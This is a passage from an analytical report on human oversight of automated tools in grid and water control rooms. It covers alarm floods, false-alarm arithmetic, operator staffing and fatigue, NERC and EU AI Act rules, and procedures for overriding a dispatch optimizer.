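During a storm in February 2016, a power failure stopped the pumps at Thames Water's Hogsmill sewage works in south-west London. Utility Week's *Thames fined £4m for pollution breaches* reports that the failure set off almost 50 alarms, which staff did not check in time. Sewage backed up through the sewers and burst out of a manhole into a park, a wood and the Hogsmill River. Agriland puts the volume at about 79 million litres. In May 2021, a court fined the company £4 million for this and three other incidents, and Thames Water (2021) apologised and promised more investment.

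According to IEMA's *Water company fined £4m for ‘catastrophic’ sewage leak*, dozens of the alarms were high priority, and staff either missed or ignored them. The remedy depends on which happened, since staff who miss alarms may need fewer of them or more colleagues on shift, while staff who ignore alarms may have seen too many false ones. If the alarms all arrived within ten minutes, their rate was almost five times the alarm-flood threshold. One power failure had stopped the pumps, so a single alarm such as "power lost, all pumps stopped" could have replaced many of them.

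Thames Water apparently had too few alarms at a sewage works near Gatwick Airport in 2017. A pump running in error sent raw sewage into a lagoon for 21 hours, and the lagoon overflowed. East Devon Watch's *Thames Water fined £3m for pumping raw sewage into rivers* (2023) reports that no alarm alerted staff and nobody checked the site, although suitable technology existed. But an Environment Agency officer quoted in Water Magazine's *Judge says Thames Water “deliberately misled” Environment Agency* (2023) said the company "didn't respond to alarms". Both accounts could be true if the lagoon had no alarm but other equipment did.

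A simple timer set to sound after six hours of continuous pumping could have covered the gap. It would have alerted staff 15 hours before the pumping ended, but given what happened at Hogsmill, we can't assume that anyone would have responded.

### Why most alarms for rare events are false

A detector can be right almost all the time and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it checks a pipe for bursts every minute and gives a false alarm in 0.5% of checks. A week has 60 × 24 × 7 = 10,080 minutes, so it produces about 50 false alarms a week. If one real burst occurs each week and the detector always catches it, about one alarm in 51 is real. More generally,

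share of alarms that are real = r × d / (r × d + n × f),

where r is the number of real events in a week, d the share of them the detector catches, n the number of checks and f the false-alarm rate. For half the alarms to be real, f would have to fall to 1 in 10,080, or about 0.01%. Early radar alerts for stopped vehicles on English motorways were mostly false for the same reason.

A detector with one real alarm in 51 may still be acceptable. If each alarm takes three minutes to check, the operator spends about two and a half hours a week on false ones. That is little time to spend on catching a failing dam gate, but a lot to spend on finding a slightly inefficient pump. The greater difficulty is that control rooms have many detectors. Two hundred like this one would produce a false alarm every minute, which is at the edge of what EEMUA 191 rates as unacceptable, even without counting real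 alarms.

Engineers can require two positive checks in a row before an alarm sounds. If the errors were independent, this would reduce false alarms to 10,080 × 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.25 a week and delay each alarm by one minute. But errors often persist from one check to the next, as when a sensor is stuck. If half of the false readings repeat at the next check, about 25 false alarms a week remain. Confirmation from a different instrument, such as a flow meter further down the pipe, is usually more useful than a second reading from the same one.

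They can also run a detector only when the event is likely. If it rains for 10% of the week, a sewer overflow detector that runs only in rain would produce five false alarms instead of 50. But it would miss an overflow caused by a blockage in dry weather.

### Alarms on the forecast and the optimizer

A forecast or optimizer can fail without warning, as FirstEnergy's alarm software did, because it may keep producing plausible numbers from bad data. Operators therefore need alarms on the tool as well as on the network. The triggers below are examples, and each company would need to set its own from past data.

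| Problem | Example of a trigger | Operator's response |
|---|---|---|
| Stale input | No new wind measurement for five minutes | Switch to a forecast that doesn't use it, and call whoever supplies the data |
| Input outside the training range | Temperature above the highest in the training data | Hold more reserve and compare with similar past days |
| Forecasts that disagree | Two demand forecasts for 7 p.m. differ by more than they did on 99% of past days | Find the input that differs, and until then plan for the costlier error |
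| Error growing against measurements | Demand exceeds the forecast by over 400 MW on average for 30 minutes | Make a load adjustment with an expiry time, and tell the forecasting team |
| Failed or reused solution | No valid new dispatch after two scheduled runs | Stop automatic instructions and begin the takeover procedure |

In 2003, MISO used a monitoring tool that did not receive line outage data in real time. After the Harding-Chamberlin line tripped, the tool still treated it as in service. NERC concluded that with current data, the tool could have revealed a dangerous overload risk as early as 15:10. An alarm on the age of the data would have warned operators not to trust the tool's results.

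A trigger based only on a value's age can miss a faulty device that sends the same old value with a new time stamp. A second trigger can look for values that never change, but engineers must switch it off for solar output at night, when a steady zero is correct. The first draft of NERC's *TOP-010-1* (2015) listed other signs of bad data, such as values outside a set range and values entered by hand to replace a measurement. A manual value is easy to forget once the sensor works again.

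**Input outside the training range.** A model has little basis for a forecast when conditions are unlike those in its training data. Checking each input separately can miss unusual combinations. Before Britain's hot school holiday in May 2026, for example, a model's training data may have included many hot days and many holidays but few hot holidays. The trigger should therefore also measure how far the combination of inputs is from the nearest past cases. The forecast's own uncertainty band isn't a reliable guide here, because it comes from the same past data.

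Disagreement between forecasts is a good warning because operators see it before they can know which forecast is right. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the forecasts are right if both models use the same weather data.

An alarm for growing error needs a minimum error size. An alarm that sounded whenever six five-minute errors in a row had the same sign would go off by chance more than four times a day, even if each error were equally likely to be positive or negative. The true number would be higher because consecutive errors usually have the same cause. The 400 MW minimum prevents alarms for runs of small errors that an operator has no reason to correct.

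**Failed or reused solution.** MISO's state estimator, the program that works out the grid's current condition from measurements, also failed to solve correctly that day because its model did not include recent line outages. The program that simulates the next failure depended on the estimator, so it didn't work properly either. An operator who sees no new warnings from such a program can easily assume the grid is safe. A dispatch optimizer that keeps showing its last good solution is just as misleading, so the screen should show when the tool calculated each solution.

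IRO-018-1(i) provides some support for these alarms, because it requires procedures that show operators the quality of their real-time data and of the analysis based on it. But it doesn't mention forecasts or machine learning, and a company could comply without an alarm for unfamiliar weather.

The new alarms can cause an alarm flood. If the data link to a large wind farm fails, the input goes stale, the forecasts diverge and the error grows, so one fault may set off three alarms. The system should show the stale input as the cause and list the other two alarms beneath it. Like any other alarm, an alarm on the model also needs a response. Telling operators that the forecast is poor is of little use if they have no authority to adjust it, no other forecast and no spare reserve.

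### Filtering alarms with machine learning

Machine learning could help by grouping alarms with the same cause, ranking them, or hiding those that seem unimportant. CIGRE says machine learning might ease problems including data overload and the growing mental load on operators. Evidence from working control rooms is scarce. EPRI's *Real Time Operations* lists aLLarMa, a prototype that lets users query alarm data through a language model. EPRI planned to try it on real data in 2025. Grid companies do not appear to have published how many important alarms such tools miss.

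A tool that answers questions is safer than one that hides alarms, but its answers depend on the data it reads. If FirstEnergy's operators had asked an assistant at 15:35 which lines had tripped, it would have found nothing after 14:14 in the alarm log, but it could have answered correctly if it read the positions of the circuit breakers. Software without machine learning that linked each breaker to its line would have helped MISO just as much.

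Filters can hide important alarms even when they work as designed. Many alarm systems suppress events that clear within seconds, and a learned filter would probably do the same. The Star-South Canton line tripped and reconnected at 14:27 after touching a tree. Such a filter would treat this as a nuisance alarm, yet the line failed for good 74 minutes later.

The choice of training data can make this worse. A filter trained on which alarms operators answered will learn to hide the ones they left unanswered, which at Hogsmill included dozens of high-priority alarms. Engineers should instead label past alarms by what happened on the network afterwards, although this takes much more work.

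Filtering out routine alarms also removes a useful sign that the alarm system is working. NERC notes that FirstEnergy's operators would normally have received scores of routine alarms in the 90 minutes after the software stalled. They didn't notice that the alarms had stopped, but operators in a control room that filters out routine alarms would not have that clue and would depend entirely on the separate monitor.

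The percentage of alarms removed is a poor measure of a filter's success. Suppose a control room receives 1,000 alarms a day, of which ten matter, and a filter removes 90% of the unimportant alarms and 2% of the important ones. The operator then sees about 109 alarms a day, which is within the ISA-18.2 target, but the filter hides an important alarm about every five days. The filter could still be an improvement if the operator used to miss more than about one in 50 of the important alarms and now catches nearly all of those that remain.

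Proving that a filter is safe takes a long time. To be 95% confident that it hides fewer than one important alarm in 1,000, engineers need to see it pass about 3,000 important alarms without hiding any. That takes 300 days at ten alarms a day, or almost 58 years at one a week. A company can test the filter on past incidents first, and then run it alongside the full alarm list without hiding anything. Once the filter is in service, operators should be able to open the list of hidden alarms, and an engineer should check a random sample from it every week. The most serious alarms, such as the loss of a major line, are few enough that the company can exempt them from filtering.

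## Staffing shifts and keeping skills

Alarms and approval screens work only if the operator has time to respond to them. A company can estimate in advance whether the operators on a shift will have enough time.

### How long an operator has for each action

Britain's control room took more than 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026, according to Dyke. The month had 43,200 minutes, so this is about 4.6 actions a minute. If five desks shared them equally (the number five is only an illustration), each action would get about 65 seconds. But operators also make telephone calls, plan ahead and keep logs, so a better estimate is

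seconds per action = 60 × desks × share of time free for checking / actions per minute.

If half their time is free, the five operators have about 32 seconds for each action. They could read a price and a volume in that time but hardly compare the chosen unit with its alternatives.

The work also comes in bursts. Prices usually change on the half hour, and many plants, batteries and international cables change their output at the same moment. NESO's slide set *Skip Rate Forum* (2025) describes how operators must then take many actions in a short time, some of them as precautions against frequency swings that may not happen. If the rate of actions doubles, the 32 seconds for each action become 16, and the control room would need about 19 desks to give every action a full minute.

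Operators therefore have to supervise more than one action at a time. Bulk dispatch lets them supervise batches. If the average batch had 20 instructions, June's actions would make 10,000 batches, or one every 22 minutes at each of the five desks. That is enough time to compare the batch's total with the expected shortfall and to look for units behind a congested line. Operators can also set limits before the busy period, such as the most power the optimizer may move in five minutes. The software can then refer only exceptions to them, such as an instruction to a battery that did not follow the previous one. If 2% of actions were exceptions, each desk would receive a little more than one an hour.

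Reviewing exceptions catches only the errors that look unusual. If a wrong input makes one gas plant seem slightly cheaper than it is all day, no single instruction will stand out. Someone therefore also needs to review a random sample of ordinary actions afterwards. Reviewing 1% of June's actions, at five minutes each, would take 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work for one person.

### Britain's extra dispatch engineers

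In December 2024, NESO promised to train a team of additional full-time dispatch engineers and have them working around the clock by spring 2025. Staffing one extra desk around the clock takes five or six people, because a year has 8,760 hours and an engineer may spend about 1,600 of them on shift after holidays, sickness and training.

By 1 May 2025, NESO listed the extra battery dispatch staff among the improvements it had delivered, along with a better algorithm in the new platform and a change that let operators instruct batteries for 30 minutes instead of 15. It had also introduced a new type of reserve. In NESO's provisional figures for 2025, the skip rate for battery offers fell from 45% in January to 38% in April, while the rate for battery bids rose from 45% in January to 62% in February and then returned to 45%.

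Nobody can separate the engineers' effect from that of these other changes. The changes also affected each other. A dispatcher with better software can use more batteries, but the software helps little if nobody has time to enter the requirement. At a public forum in January 2026, NESO explained the fall in skip rates without mentioning the extra staff, but its answer was short, so the omission is weak evidence that the staff mattered less.

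NESO could have measured the new desk's effect by opening it only on randomly chosen shifts while the team was still in training. Once the desk was open around the clock, there were no shifts without it to use for comparison.

NESO's *End-Scheme Incentives Report* (2025) says that new security vetting has made it harder to hire experienced power system engineers, and that the company has saved less than it expected on overtime and training. It also says that having more full-time staff has reduced the reliance on overtime. A company that still has to hire the people who will supervise a new tool should therefore expect to be short-staffed when it first runs the tool.

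### Certification and training on North American grids

NERC has one standard for certifying operators and another for training them. The current versions appear to be PER-003-2 and PER-005-2, since NBEUB lists both without a successor.

NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* (PER-003-2) requires a certified operator at every real-time position that controls the bulk power grid. Trainees and other uncertified people may do the work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who remains responsible for it. The certificates cover subjects such as balancing, voltage, protection and emergencies, but the standard does not list supervising a forecast or an optimizer among them.

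The standard also leaves the number of positions to the company. A grid company that merged two desks after buying an optimizer would still comply if the remaining desk had a certified operator, even if that operator now had half as much time for each decision.

NERC's *Reliability Standard PER-005-2* requires each company to write its own list of the real-time tasks that affect reliability, review it every calendar year and train its operators for those tasks. The company must verify "at least once" that each operator can perform each assigned task, and do so again within six months if it changes a task or adds a new one. Companies responsible for operating limits whose violation could spread failures across a wide area must also provide emergency training on a simulator or similar technology. The standard doesn't specify how many hours this training should last or how often operators should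 repeat it.

Much therefore depends on which tasks the company lists. If the list includes "dispatch by hand after the optimizer fails", every operator assigned to that task has to show once that they can do it. An operator who passed in 2019 doesn't have to pass again unless the task changes, although the skill may have faded. If a supplier changes the optimizer every three months, the six-month limit could also let operators work with two new versions before the company has to verify that they can handle the first change.

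Certificates expire, and a separate NERC manual sets out the conditions for keeping them. Companies keep the training records required by PER-005-2 for auditors to inspect. They do not submit them to the federal energy regulator, FERC, so outsiders can't use the records to test whether companies that train more handle disturbances better.

### Water plants with nobody on site

American states license the operators of drinking water plants, generally with higher grades for larger and more complex plants. Federal guidelines call for a certified operator to be available on every shift, but being on call can count, so the guidelines don't necessarily require anyone to be at the plant.

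Many states base their design rules on the Ten States Standards, which ten American states and Ontario write together. The 2012 edition, published as the Great Lakes–Upper Mississippi River Board's *Recommended Standards for Water Works*, includes a policy on prefabricated plants. Under that policy, plants treating river or lake water need full-time operators unless the state has approved an automation plan, and they must have a full manual override however automated they are. The Minnesota Department of Health's *10 States Standards* lists a 2022 edition as current.

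The Wisconsin Administrative Code shows what a state may require before a plant runs unattended. The plant needs alarms for flooding, power failure, intruders, failed equipment and wrong chemical doses. Its manual must describe how operators respond to the alarms, name the primary and secondary responders, and explain how staff test the control and communication systems. An operator must visit every day, and others must be on standby while the plant is empty. The controls need battery backup, and operators must be able to override every function by hand.

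These conditions replace continuous attention with a quick response, so the plant has to be safe until someone arrives. Suppose the chlorine feeder fails at 2 a.m. and the standby operator is an hour away. A plant that produces 300 m³ an hour would send that much poorly disinfected water towards customers before the operator arrived. If the plant shuts itself down instead, customers draw on the treated water in storage. With a night demand of 200 m³ an hour, an hour's travel and a three-hour repair, the tanks must hold at least 800 m³ of usable water. The same failure at 6 a.m., when demand is several times higher, would require much more.

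Unattended operation suits a plant with a steady groundwater supply and large tanks better than one on a river that turns muddy within an hour of a storm. Having staff on site doesn't guarantee a quick recovery, as the Richmond water crisis of January 2025 showed.

### Nights, quiet hours and sudden work

The calculation for Britain is too optimistic because it treats an operator at 4 a.m. as equal to one at 10 a.m. Evidence from other control rooms suggests operators tire more at night even when they have less to do. The review *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* describes a study of 13 air traffic controllers who reported the most fatigue on the night shift, despite handling fewer aircraft, and the least on the evening shift, which had the most traffic.

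*Fatigue as a key human factor in complex sociotechnical systems* reports a similar pattern among operators who monitor shipping in Spain. Their fatigue, sleepiness and mental workload rose during every shift, but much more at night. However, the night shift lasted ten hours and the others seven, so the effect of the time of day can't be separated from that of the longer hours. The operators also had no scheduled rest periods.

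The timing of famous disasters is poor evidence that night work causes them, because anyone could choose daytime examples instead. *Effects of Shift Work on Cognitive Performance, Sleep Quality, and Sleepiness* is among the papers that blame night work, citing Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and Bhopal, which all happened at night. But the 2003 blackout spread from Ohio in the afternoon, and the Iberian grid collapsed just after midday.

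Low workload is a problem during the day too. In *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention* (Rey-Becerra, Tegtmeier and colleagues, 2026), six operators at a German energy company said that long periods of passive monitoring left them bored and less attentive. When the network failed, they faced too much information and several tasks at once, and they found the sudden change from calm to high pressure especially exhausting. Six interviews at one company can't show how common this is. The researchers also tested questionnaires for measuring such strain, but on 96 volunteers doing simulated tasks, so the results don't show how real operators cope. The researchers know of no standard method for judging whether assistance systems help operators, which makes it hard for a company to check a supplier's claim that its tool reduces strain.

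An optimizer that takes over the routine instructions could make these swings larger. *Control Room Operators' Cue Utilization Predicts Cognitive Resource Consumption* describes research in which clearer signals helped people who monitor for long periods. Useful work, such as preparing for the next possible line failure, could also keep an operator alert.

*Identifying NPP operator stressors using grounded theory*, a study of nuclear plant operators, supports an earlier finding that the risk of fatigue rises markedly after six hours of continuous work. Operators in *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* worked 12-hour shifts for five days, then had five days off. Their handovers took five to ten minutes at each workstation.

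The handover is short for an operator who has been away for five days. The incoming operator needs to know about the network, which forecast has been performing poorly, which load adjustments are still active, and which units a colleague has excluded from the optimizer. If the outgoing operator forgets to mention a 500 MW adjustment, the incoming operator may add another 500 MW for the same reason. A screen that lists every active override would be safer than relying on a tired person's memory.

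*Safe limits on work hours for the nursing profession*, a review that compares several industries, reports that Canada's nuclear regulator requires companies to limit working hours, provide time to recover and give a scientific reason for the limits they choose. NERC's certification and training standards contain no such requirement. A grid company can therefore comply with these standards even when its certified operators are too tired to supervise well.

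### Losing and practising manual skills

The fatigue studies offer little evidence on how quickly operators forget how to dispatch by hand. Bainbridge's argument that unused skills fade is plausible, but control rooms do not appear to have published measurements of the rate. A company can at least calculate how much practice its operators get. Suppose an optimizer fails four times a year at random, and each operator is on shift for 18% of the year, as in the staffing example above. Each operator would then have a 0.82⁴, or about 45%, chance of going the whole year without a real takeover, and a more reliable optimizer would raise that chance.

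A simulator can provide the missing practice. The instructor can repeat a rare failure, make it worse or pause it to discuss a decision, and nobody loses power if the operator makes a mistake. But the simulator must behave like the tools in the control room. An operator who practises with last year's optimizer may learn to expect a warning that the new version no longer gives. NESO has had to revise its plans for future simulators to match the delivery dates of its new dispatch and network software.

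Operators' time is often the main resource that training uses. If each operator spends an extra 40 hours a year on the simulator, time on shift falls from 1,600 to 1,560 hours. A control room with ten desks then needs about 56 people instead of 55 to keep every desk open. If the company doesn't hire anyone, the training takes place on rest days. According to the nuclear operators' study, extensive training can add to the strain on people who have not yet recovered from their shifts, so training on rest days could make supervision worse.

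Practice on the real network is more convincing because the calls, delays and consequences are real. An operator might dispatch by hand for an hour while the optimizer keeps calculating but sends no instructions. The team can then compare the two results and see where the operator did better, which a company rarely learns when the optimizer is always in control.

The cost of practising dispatch by hand can be estimated from NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum* (2026), which reports that skips cost £2.9 million a month, or 3.5% of the cost of energy balancing. This implies that energy balancing costs about £113,000 an hour. If dispatching by hand were 5% more expensive, each hour of practice would cost about £5,700. An hour of practice a month for each of five shift teams would cost roughly £340,000 a year.

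The risk is harder to estimate. A mistake during live practice could cause a real shortage, so the company should limit practice to one desk, hold extra reserve and agree beforehand when the optimizer takes over again. With these precautions, operators practise mainly in calm conditions, but most difficult takeovers happen in bad ones, so they still need the simulator to practise for storms and multiple failures.

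Operators should also practise what they would have to do if the bulk dispatch optimizer failed. They could not reproduce its hundreds of small battery instructions, and would probably use a few large plants instead, at a higher cost. Exercises in imitating the optimizer would therefore teach them the wrong skill.

Water supply is better suited to live practice because the tanks give operators time to correct a mistake. An operator could run the pumps by hand on an ordinary morning and return them to automatic control if the water in the tank falls below an agreed level. Dam operators can't create a flood for practice, so they depend almost entirely on simulated events.

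### What happens to the time saved

Supporters of these tools expect them to free operators to work on harder problems. Before the first version of the new British platform came out, National Grid ESO said bulk dispatch would "alleviate control room workload". An operator who no longer types each instruction has more time to study the evening peak or a weak part of the network.

But the amount of work can grow too. By December 2024, according to NESO, the number of balancing actions had risen tenfold as more units joined the market and the new platform came into use. If bulk dispatch cut the operator's time per instruction from 30 seconds to two, it would be 15 times as fast. With ten times as many instructions, though, work that used to take 30 seconds would still take 20, a saving of only a third.

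Critics expect managers to take any time left over by cutting staff or adding duties. Evidence from water treatment supports this view. According to a research summary published by the bookseller Blackwell's, many utilities run plants unattended part of the time to save money, so freeing operators for harder problems was clearly not the only aim. The water did not necessarily become less safe, since automatic monitoring may catch some faults sooner than a person would.

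In Britain, NESO added dispatchers after it introduced the platform, contrary to the critics' predictions. Its staffing plans are less clear. NESO expects the grid's complexity to exceed "un-aided human cognitive capacity" soon, and an outside review of its control room recommended auditing human factors and reviewing roles and staffing. NESO also wants the control room to do more data checking, market analysis, decision logging and customer liaison. Operators will have more support if new specialists do this work, but if the operators on shift do it, they may have no more time to supervise the optimizer than before.

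Managers can cut too many operators because they see the average workload. Suppose five operators are each busy for 40% of a normal shift, and a tool reduces this to 25%. That is enough work for 1.25 people, so two operators seem sufficient. If a storm then quadruples the work, the shift needs five people again, and colleagues who have to drive in through the storm may arrive too late.

A company can guard against this by basing minimum shift staffing on its busiest hours, including hours when the tool has failed. It should also record how operators spend their time before and after installing the tool. If they spend the saved hours studying the next day's risks, the supporters are right about that control room. If they spend them on customer queries and reports, managers can move that work to someone who is not on shift.

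## Giving operators the right to overrule

An operator who has time to check a tool's action may still be unable to stop it. The company may not allow operators to stop it, the stop button may not do what the operator expects, or the operator may fear the consequences of pressing the button. To have a real right to override, an operator needs legal authority, a working control, enough information and time, and protection from blame for a reasonable decision.

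### What an override right consists of

An operator has legal authority if the law and the company's rules let them act without asking someone more senior. Wivenhoe's engineers have forecasts, working gates and often hours to decide, but they normally need a senior official's authorisation to depart from the manual.

An override control works if it changes what the equipment does and the change lasts. Suppose an operator cuts a battery's output from 80 MW to 20 MW, but the optimizer, which runs every five minutes, sends 80 MW again on its next run. The operator has the authority and may be right, yet the override lasts five minutes at most. For it to last longer, the optimizer has to treat the 20 MW as a fixed limit and plan the rest of the dispatch around it. A control can also stop too much. If operators can refuse one bad instruction only by switching off dispatch for the whole country,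 they will accept many bad instructions.

Operators may lack the information or time to act even when their controls work. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators could still switch equipment but didn't know which lines had tripped. Spain's operators could connect shunt reactors in 2025, but the final collapse happened too fast for them to respond.

A lack of protection from blame is harder to notice, because it doesn't show up in any test of the equipment. An operator who wrongly refuses a dispatch has made a visible personal decision, while one who accepts a bad dispatch can point to the software. Suppose both mistakes would do equal harm. The operator should then override whenever the tool is more likely to be wrong than right. But an operator who expects three times as much blame for a mistaken override as for a mistaken acceptance is personally better off overriding only when

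probability that the tool is wrong > 3 / (3 + 1) = 75%.

When this operator thinks the chance that the tool is wrong is between 50% and 75%, they still follow it. The incentive can also reverse. After a blackout that everyone blames on too much trust in software, operators may override too readily.

### What NERC's standards require

NERC's white paper on AI leaves the final input to operators, but NERC's binding rules on authority are in two standards that don't mention AI.

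Under NERC's *TOP-001-6*, every company that runs a transmission grid or balances supply and demand must maintain reliability, through its own actions or by issuing operating instructions. Power stations and local network companies must obey these instructions unless they physically can't, or unless obeying would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. If they can't comply, they must say so. NERC's *IRO-001-4* requires the grid companies themselves to obey their reliability coordinator, with the same exceptions. FERC says the coordinators have the highest level of authority.

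These rules are binding because the federal regulator, FERC, approves them under section 215 of the Federal Power Act. FERC's *Order No. 817* (2015) approved an earlier set of revisions. TOP-001-6 and IRO-001-4 appear to be the current versions. AESO's *Alberta Reliability Standard Transmission Operations TOP-001-AB-6*, which is based on TOP-001-6, takes effect in Alberta in January 2028.

Cost and software advice are not among the exceptions. If a grid company's operator tells a power station to raise its output by 50 MW, the station can't refuse on the grounds that its optimizer found a more profitable plan. The grid company can't excuse an overloaded line by showing that its optimizer recommended no action. When monitoring shows a flow above its limit, the company must start its plan to reduce it. Where two limits differ, it must follow the stricter one, so an operator who overrides a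 dispatch based on the looser limit is following the standard.

NERC uses "Transmission Operator" to mean a company and "System Operators" to mean the people on shift. TOP-001-6 gives System Operators authority by name in only two requirements, which say that companies must let them approve planned outages and maintenance of control equipment, monitoring and assessment tools, and communication links. An operator can stop the IT department from updating a monitoring tool during a storm, for example. But the standard does not expressly say that the person on shift may overrule an optimizer, so the company has to grant that authority in its own procedures. The standard also does not prevent the company from punishing an operator for a reasonable override that turned out badly.

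### Safety components under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and the companies that supply and use them. Its strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems, which include safety components used in operating road traffic and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity.

The EU narrowed this category in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. A tool used solely for non-safety purposes, such as optimising performance or efficiency, does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

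The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the category narrowly. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the tool must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and the company using it must have been designated a critical entity by its government. A pressure monitor could therefore be high-risk at a designated water company but not at a smaller, undesignated one. The table gives some of the Commission's examples.

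| Field | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdowns | Forecasting demand; forecasting imbalances, for example 15 minutes ahead; warning the control room of a likely outage |
| Water | Sensing pressure in the supply network; predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | None given |
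| Road traffic | Monitoring traffic and adjusting traffic lights | Analysing traffic flow without changing the signals |

An ordinary demand forecast is therefore not a safety component under the draft. The Commission reasons that other systems handle the core safety functions. More surprisingly, it also excludes imbalance forecasts. It accepts that a faulty one could lead to poor dispatch and affect grid stability, but sees no direct link between the forecast and harm.

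The answer could change if a company's software automatically disconnected customers whenever forecast demand exceeded supply. A forecast error could then cut power to someone's medical equipment, and the company would find it hard to argue that the forecast only improved efficiency.

The draft also leaves the boundary unclear for anomaly detection, which is high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions but not when it merely flags unusual data for an operator to check. A single screen could easily do both. The law firm Cuatrecasas points out that human involvement does not by itself rule out a high-risk classification, so adding an approval button would not settle the matter.

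The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

### What Article 14 requires, and when

Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

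Article 14 does not require an operator to approve every action. Oversight has to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so a program that adjusts traffic lights every few seconds could comply if operators can follow what it is doing and stop it. Together, the two articles cover authority, controls and information, but they set no minimum time for a decision and do not protect the operator from blame.

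The 2026 amendment left Article 14 unchanged but postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The table combines dates from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, with McCann FitzGerald's dates for older systems.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, but not the requirements for high-risk systems |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in infrastructure and other listed areas |
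| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for public authorities that use older high-risk systems |

As of December 2026, no control room has to comply with Article 14 yet. A private grid company that starts using a high-risk tool in November 2027 may never have to, unless the tool's design changes significantly. It is unclear what counts as a significant change for a model that engineers retrain every month. Suppliers also lack detailed technical standards. By October 2026, Europe's standards bodies had published only one of the standards the Act relies on, and it covers quality management.

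Picault and Goubet (2026), who work at the French grid company RTE, write in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* that the Act mandates human oversight because power grids are critical infrastructure. Their claim goes further than the draft guidelines, which leave out many grid tools. The paper's design principles are sensible in any case. Picault and Goubet want audit logs and explicit expert validation of critical actions. They would also limit each person's tools by role, so that operators could not use planners' tools for changing the network's structure.

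### The guidance from CISA and its partners

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025), issued with partners in six other countries, is voluntary but more practical. It advises companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

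Where AI does change how equipment is controlled, the guidance suggests safety thresholds or separate sensors to signal when a person should step in. For example, an optimizer might charge and discharge batteries freely until a line reaches 90% of its capacity, then wait for the operator. The threshold has to leave the operator enough time to respond.

CISA also wants every AI-enabled process to have a way back to conventional automation or manual control. It advises companies to set performance thresholds below which they stop using the AI, and to explain in their incident plans how to bypass or replace it.

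Two smaller recommendations are especially useful for overrides. Contracts with equipment suppliers should specify when the customer can disable AI features. Without such a clause, an operator might be authorized to switch off a feature but have no way to do it. Logs should also record the AI's decisions under a separate identity. Otherwise an investigator can't tell whether a person or the software changed a setting.

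The guidance says that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, and it recommends defining everyone's role to avoid confusion over liability. This is little help to an operator who has 20 seconds to check an action. A company that makes the operator responsible for that check should first measure how long it takes.

CISA is stricter about large language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing based on research by Tim Roxey, a former NERC security chief, and a group of control-system suppliers, rules out autonomous control by generative AI where failure would have severe consequences. A human "command broker" would have to make the final decision. Roxey and the suppliers object mainly because a generative model can respond differently to the same input.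 They are more willing to accept machine learning that behaves predictably. But a predictable model can still be wrong, and may repeat the same error whenever similar conditions occur.

### A procedure for overriding an optimizer

An operator on a night shift needs specific rules. The ones below are an example for a dispatch optimizer, and each company would have to set the numbers for its own network.

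| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| What may one operator do alone? | Refuse an instruction, hold a unit at its present output, or adjust the forecast by up to 500 MW |
| What needs a second person? | A larger adjustment, switching off the whole optimizer, or relaxing a safety limit |
| How long does an override last? | One hour, with a warning ten minutes before it ends; renewing it requires a new reason |
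| When may the optimizer resume? | When its inputs are sound and an operator has checked the first dispatch it would send |
| Whom does the operator tell? | The affected plants and neighbouring control rooms, and the reliability coordinator if an emergency could result |
| What does the operator record? | The optimizer's proposal, the action taken instead, the reason and the expected result |

Any certified operator should be able to stop a single bad instruction alone and at once. A second person should check actions that affect the whole grid or remove a protection. If harm would occur before that person could respond, the operator should act first and have a colleague check the decision within five minutes. To get an independent opinion, the operator should describe the problem before proposing a solution.

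Operators sometimes forget to remove overrides. If they make 12 a day and forget 5% of them, about four a week stay in place after they are no longer needed. Automatic expiry solves this, but it would be dangerous for some overrides. If an operator has locked a sewer gate because a crew is working in the pipe, the lock must stay on until the crew confirms that everyone is out.

After an hour of manual dispatch, the optimizer's plan may differ from the plants' actual output by 600 MW. Switching the optimizer back on could move all 600 MW at once. Limiting the change to 100 MW every five minutes spreads it over half an hour, so operators can watch its effect.

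If operators don't tell a neighbouring control room about an override, its staff may see an unexplained change of 300 MW and try to correct it, which could undo the override. TOP-001-6 already requires grid companies to inform their reliability coordinator, and other companies they know are affected, of operations that could lead to an emergency. Grid companies must also report unplanned outages of control, monitoring or assessment tools that last 30 minutes or more. Switching off a faulty optimizer for an hour could fall under this rule if the company uses it for control, monitoring or assessment.

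Wivenhoe Dam's flood log recorded the gate movements in 2011 but not what the engineers were trying to achieve. Operators who overrule a forecast can record their reason without typing a report during an emergency. They could choose from a short list, such as "wrong input", "network risk", "information by telephone" or "precaution", and add a voice note. They should also record the result they expect, specifically enough to check later, for example "demand 300 MW above forecast until 8 p.m."

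### Whether free overriding costs too much

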